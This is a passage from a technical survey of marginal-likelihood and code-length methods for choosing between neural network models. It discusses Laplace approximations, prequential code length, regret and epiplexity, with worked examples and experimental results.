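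*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) addresses a different defect. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply the weights into such a unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function, but its Laplace estimate changes.

For example, let f(x) = v × max(0, ux), with positive inputs, a prior precision of 1 and a sum of squared inputs equal to 100 times the noise variance. The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 both give f(x) = x, but their combined penalties are 3.65 and 54.6 nats. Choosing the best prior precision for each setting reduces the gap to 3.9 nats. The exact marginal likelihood does not depend on which setting is used, because it integrates over both.

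Pal and Rai rescaled a network trained on Fashion-MNIST in twenty random ways that left its outputs unchanged. The Laplace estimates differed by up to 34,700 nats, and the selected prior precisions by a factor of 4.1. They then compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with layers of 64 and 128 units. Rescaling the narrower network strongly and the wider one mildly, again without changing their outputs, reversed their ranking in every comparison.

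To remedy this, they bring each network to a standard form before applying the Laplace approximation. They adjust the sizes of every hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights to satisfy a fixed balance, which they choose by marginal likelihood. All the rescaled versions of a network then get the same estimate, apart from rounding. This makes the ranking consistent but not necessarily correct, because the estimate still includes only one peak.

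The random rescalings exaggerate the problem somewhat. Among equivalent settings, a Gaussian prior with the same precision for every weight favours the one with the smallest weights, so a network trained exactly to a posterior peak would already be balanced. But training does not always get that close to a peak. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with no artificial rescaling, the standard form reduced the test loss from 0.877 to 0.734 nats and left accuracy almost unchanged at 77%.

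Pal and Rai also tested ResNets with up to 101 layers on CIFAR-100. The full method doesn't work with these networks because they use batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, so the tests covered only the last layer. The trained networks were already close to the standard form, and their predictions hardly changed. These tests are too limited to show whether a Laplace estimate could rank large pretrained models, which have most of their weights outside the last layer.

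## Can the losses of one training run take its place?

The losses from a training run can stand in for the marginal likelihood in some comparisons, provided we record each loss before the learner trains on that data. The log marginal likelihood is a sum of scores for predicting data the model hasn't yet learned from, and any learner that takes in its data in stages produces similar scores. For linear models and infinitely wide neural networks, theorems connect the sum of the losses to the log marginal likelihood. For ordinary networks, the sum measures the network and its training procedure together, and the evidence for using it in place of the marginal likelihood is mostly experimental.

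### One posterior sample at a time

Lyle and colleagues begin with a Bayesian learner. Before each observation, they draw one setting of the weights from the current posterior and record the log likelihood those weights give the observation. On average, the sum of these log likelihoods is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

We can find the gap from Bayes' rule. Let D stand for the observations before yᵢ. Learning from yᵢ multiplies the posterior density at w by p(yᵢ | w, M) / p(yᵢ | D, M). Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior before yᵢ gives

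E[log p(yᵢ | w, M)] = log p(yᵢ | D, M) − KL(posterior before yᵢ, posterior after yᵢ)

The total is therefore lower than the log marginal likelihood by the sum of the KL divergences between successive posteriors. This gap is large in the two-point example.

| Model | Log marginal likelihood | Expected total from single samples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −1.512 | −9.990 | 8.478 |
| Unconstrained | −2.756 | −18.585 | 15.829 |
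| Antisymmetric | −10.084 | −26.354 | 16.270 |

The ranking is correct here, but the bound penalises wide priors much more heavily than the marginal likelihood does. If we give the symmetric model a prior variance of 10,000, its score for y₁ is −5.5 nats under the marginal likelihood and about −50,000 under the bound. The marginal likelihood's penalty grows with the logarithm of the variance, while the bound's grows with the variance itself.

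Drawing k samples at each step and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound on the log marginal likelihood, and the gap shrinks as k grows. When the predictions are Gaussian, a third version uses the samples to estimate the mean and variance of each prediction. This version had the smallest error when Lyle and colleagues used only a few samples.

### From sampling to gradient descent

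For some models, ordinary training can produce the posterior samples. One example is the earlier regression f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with the single noiseless observation y = 2 at x = (1, 1). Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until they sum to 2, so their difference stays the same. If we draw the starting weights from a standard Gaussian prior, the final weights sum to 2 and their difference still has its prior distribution. This is exactly the Bayesian posterior, because the observation fixes the sum and carries no information about the difference.

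The same holds for noiseless linear regression with more weights than observations. Lyle and colleagues train such a model to convergence on the first i − 1 observations, record its squared error on the next one, and repeat this for each observation. They prove that the sum of these errors, after scaling and adding a constant, gives the lower bound above. A modified procedure covers noisy observations. The result also extends to infinitely wide networks trained with a particular form of gradient descent, because those networks behave like Gaussian processes. If training stops early, the samples are only approximate.

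They tested the estimators on three choices for linear models: the number of input features, the prior variance and a lengthscale. In the first task, each of 15 features was the target plus noise, and up to 15 more were pure noise. All the estimators picked the model with exactly the 15 informative features, as the marginal likelihood did, and they agreed with it on the best model in the other two tasks. On handwritten digits, the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide convolutional network had a higher bound than its fully connected counterpart.

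Another experiment fitted a weighted sum of the models' predictions to the data. The model with the highest marginal likelihood received the largest weight when each prediction used only earlier observations. But the weights did not rank the models consistently when the predictions came from posteriors trained on all the data, including the values being predicted.

Lyle and colleagues offer only a conjecture for finite networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one small batch of data at a time. They suggest that the training loss will fall quickly if an update on one batch also improves predictions on the others, so the sum of training losses should indicate how well the network generalises. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks of various sizes on Fashion-MNIST and found a strong correlation between this sum and the test loss. They describe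 this evidence as preliminary.

The conjecture is most plausible for the first pass through the data, when every batch is new to the network. On later passes, the network has already trained on each batch, so a falling loss may reflect memorisation. A network that quickly memorised random labels would also have a low sum of losses over a long run.

### Do faster learners have higher marginal likelihoods?

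Lyle and colleagues wrote that "models which train faster" will obtain a higher marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues found a counterexample in the two models of a Gaussian mean described earlier. The model with the wide prior learned faster but had the lower marginal likelihood because its first few predictions were poor. Lotfi and colleagues averaged the learning curves over 100 orderings of the data, so an unlucky order does not explain the result.

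They add that the claim seems to assume that all models give the first observation the same probability. The symmetric model with a prior variance of 10,000 breaks that assumption.

The dispute is partly about the word "faster". The claim is true by the product rule if "faster" means a smaller area under the learning curve, but it can fail if "faster" means needing fewer observations to become accurate, which is how Lyle and colleagues define it. Treating the starting losses as equal is a reasonable approximation for many untrained ten-class classifiers, which give each class a probability near 0.1 and so begin with a loss of about 2.3 nats, but their learning curves can still cross.

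Lotfi and colleagues saw such crossings among six image classifiers on CIFAR-10. DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet learned faster than ResNet-18 and VGG19 but ranked below them with more data, so learning speed did not reliably identify the best final network either.

### The prequential code length

For a trained network, a more careful total is the prequential code length. We divide the data into blocks, train on the earlier blocks, and add up the losses on the next block before training on it. For blocks B₁, …, B_K, with ŵₜ the weights after training on the first t blocks, the code length is

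L = Σₜ Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | ŵₜ), for t = 0, …, K − 1 and i in Bₜ₊₁

The name comes from data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, the untrained network and the training program, including its random seed. The sender encodes the labels of each block using the current network's probabilities. The receiver decodes them, and both then run the same training step, so their networks always match and the sender never transmits weights. L is the length of the whole message in bits, apart from rounding.

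Suppose eight labels, six 1s and two 0s, are split into blocks of 1, 1, 2 and 4. After training on n labels, k of which are 1, the learner predicts that the next label is 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). It does not update within a block.

| Block | Labels, first order | Bits | Labels, second order | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2.42 | 1, 1 | 4.00 |
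| 4 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3.34 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.00 |
| Total | | 7.34 | | 9.58 |

If the learner updated after every label, it would be exactly Bayesian with a uniform prior, and both orders would take 7.98 bits. With blocks, the two totals differ because the learner does not use what one label in a block implies about the others. For a trained network, the totals would generally differ even if it updated after every label, because training keeps one setting of the weights instead of averaging over the posterior.

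In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show that a language model's loss can depend on the order of the data within each example. They trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the final board followed by the moves. By the product rule, an ideal predictor would have the same total loss in both orders. But models trained with enough computation to learn more than surface patterns had a higher loss when the board came first, because they then had to infer the moves that led to it.

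The code length also depends on the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of passes and the random seed, which are now part of the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) regard this as an advantage in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they learn from data. They point out that an aggressive learning rate could reach a lower final loss but have a longer code because its early predictions are worse. To compare architectures, we therefore need to hold the procedure fixed or treat each combination of architecture and procedure as a separate candidate.

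Even with these changes, for fixed inputs and a fixed procedure, the probabilities that the code assigns to all possible label sequences sum to one, as they do under the marginal likelihood. This means no training procedure can give every dataset a short code, so the code length still penalises flexibility.

### Regret and the generalisation gap

In the modulo-19 example, the straight-line model needs 8.5 bits for its first two observations and none afterwards. That is also the number of bits needed to pick out one of 361 lines. It suggests that we could measure what a learner has learned by subtracting its final training loss from its code length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, study this difference, which they call the prequential regret:

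regret = prequential code length − total loss of the final network on the training data

In the eight-label example, the final learner gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, so its training loss is 6.56 bits. The regret is 0.78 bits for the first order and 3.02 bits for the second. Regret corresponds to the complexity penalty in the marginal likelihood, and the code length corresponds to the marginal likelihood as a whole.

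Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the information the trained weights contain about the labels, given the inputs. If training is deterministic, this is the average number of bits needed to specify the trained weights to someone who has the inputs and the training program but not the labels. The proof assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as much probability as this person would after being told the weights. Underfitting breaks this assumption, and strong memorisation can also break it when the weights almost reveal the labels. Nobody can check the assumption directly for a realistic network.

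Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on test error, using a theorem by Blum and Langford that links short descriptions to generalisation. The theorem takes m + n labelled examples and splits them at random into m for training and n for testing. Yang and colleagues add the length of a description of which examples were in the training set, and this extra term makes the bound too weak to exclude any test error. With two training and two test examples, for instance, there are six possible splits. If the network gets both training examples right and both test examples wrong, a random split would separate the errors this way with probability 1/6. For a failure probability of δ, the bound excludes only outcomes with a probability below δ/12, even with zero regret, so it cannot exclude this one. The same happens for any m and n, since every outcome that can occur has at least the probability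 of one split. Their second bound, for randomised training, is uninformative because it contains the same term.

The case for regret therefore rests on the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three depths, three weight decays, three batch sizes, four random seeds and five subsets of 15,000 images. They split the images into up to 40 blocks of growing size and continued training the same network from block to block. They coded the first block by giving all ten classes equal probability. Following an earlier study, they reported correlations only for networks with a training accuracy above 85%.

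| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Pearson correlation with the gap in loss | Pearson correlation with the gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.921 | 0.917 |
| Best earlier measure in the comparison | 0.844 | 0.720 |
| Estimated information in the weights | 0.251 | 0.078 |

The gap is the difference between test and training performance. The CIFAR-100 experiment used 99 networks trained on all 50,000 images, with varying depth, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The correlations again exceeded 0.9. Three networks had negative regret, all with weight decay so strong that they classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

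Some of this correlation is built in, because regret and the gap in loss both subtract the final training loss. Before that subtraction, regret is an average loss on images the network had not yet trained on, much like a test loss. With 40 blocks growing at a constant rate, networks trained on more than half of the data predict nearly half of the images. The results show that a training run can provide this information without a separate test set, but they don't show that regret adds anything to a held-out score. On the stated schedule for CIFAR-10, the staged training also takes roughly six times the computation of training the final network alone.

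Regret is also the wrong quantity for choosing the best predictor. A network that performs equally badly on training and test images has no generalization gap, and may have little regret. The full code length avoids this problem because poor predictions increase it.

### Subtracting the test loss instead

Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as the code length minus a different baseline, n times the final network's average test loss. They want to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one.

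Regret and excess description length differ when a network memorises random labels. Suppose a network predicts each of 1,000 random labels from ten classes at chance before training on it, and eventually memorises them all. Its code length is about 3,322 bits and its final training loss is close to zero, so its regret is also about 3,322 bits. If its predictions on new data stay at chance, its excess description length is zero, because it learned nothing that generalises. If it becomes confident in wrong answers, its test loss rises and the excess becomes negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is non-negative on average when no training update raises the expected loss on new data.

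They also describe the excess per example as an upper bound on how much training improves the expected loss, but by their own formula it is a lower bound. Suppose the expected losses before four successive observations are 3, 1, 1 and 1 bits, and the final test loss is 1 bit. The excess is 6 − 4 = 2 bits, or 0.5 bits per example, while the expected loss fell by 2 bits per example. The excess per example is smaller because it compares the final loss with the average loss during training, not with the loss before training.

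### Measuring the structure in data

Finzi and colleagues use a similar calculation to compare datasets. Among programs that run within a limit on computing time, they find the one that minimizes the program's length plus the length of the data encoded with it. They define epiplexity as the length of that program. The program captures what a learner with that much computation can extract from the data, and the rest looks random to the learner. They estimate epiplexity as the area between the training loss curve and its final level, measuring the loss on each batch before the network trains on it.

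They tested this on cellular automata, rows of binary cells that change repeatedly according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict the result of 48 steps. The loss fell almost at once for rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, and did not fall for rule 30, whose output looks random, so the area between the loss curve and the final loss was small for both. For rule 54, which mixes order and unpredictability, the loss kept falling slowly and the area was large.

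In model selection, where we compare learners on the same data, a large area above the same final loss means slow learning. If we instead compare datasets using the same learner, a large area means there was more to learn, so Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity as a guide to choosing data.

They acknowledge that the estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound on a description length from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound on anything. A program of the estimated length also might not run within the time limit. They therefore use a second, slower method, which trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to send those samples. The loss-curve estimate was usually several times larger than the one from this method, but the two correlated well across their datasets, particularly among similar ones. This suggests that the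 area is more useful for ranking datasets than for measuring the information in a network.

### Predicting which feature a network will use

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use code lengths to predict which of several features a network will rely on. For N training examples, they describe the expected total cost of using a feature as

cost = bits to describe the predictor + N × expected loss per example

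They estimate the first term from the excess loss that a network accumulates while learning that feature alone. The feature that needs the fewest bits in total can change as N grows. Suppose a predictor based on colour takes 50 bits to describe and leaves a loss of 0.81 bits per image, while one based on shape takes 2,000 bits to describe and leaves no loss. Colour needs fewer bits in total up to about 2,400 images, where 0.81N equals the 1,950-bit difference in description length, and shape needs fewer after that.

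To test this, they trained small fully connected networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one version, the digit's colour matched the label in three quarters of the images, but its shape always determined the label. The networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to shape when they had more data. In another version, the shape gave the wrong label 15% of the time, and each image had a column of pixels containing one of 100 patterns, which indicated how colour and label were related in that image. With enough data, the networks stopped relying on shape and learned the patterns.

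The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across different noise levels and numbers of patterns. This is a more demanding test than correlating regret with the generalisation gap, because the code lengths came from networks trained on one informative feature, while the predictions were about networks that could use all the features. But the networks were small, and they moved gradually from one feature to another instead of switching at once.

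The second version also shows that a predictor with a short code can be fragile. The patterns help on new images that contain the same patterns, so learning them rightly shortens the code. On images with new patterns, that predictor could fail, while one based on shape would still be right 85% of the time. In this experiment, stopping at a smaller training set would have kept the networks relying on shape, the more robust feature.
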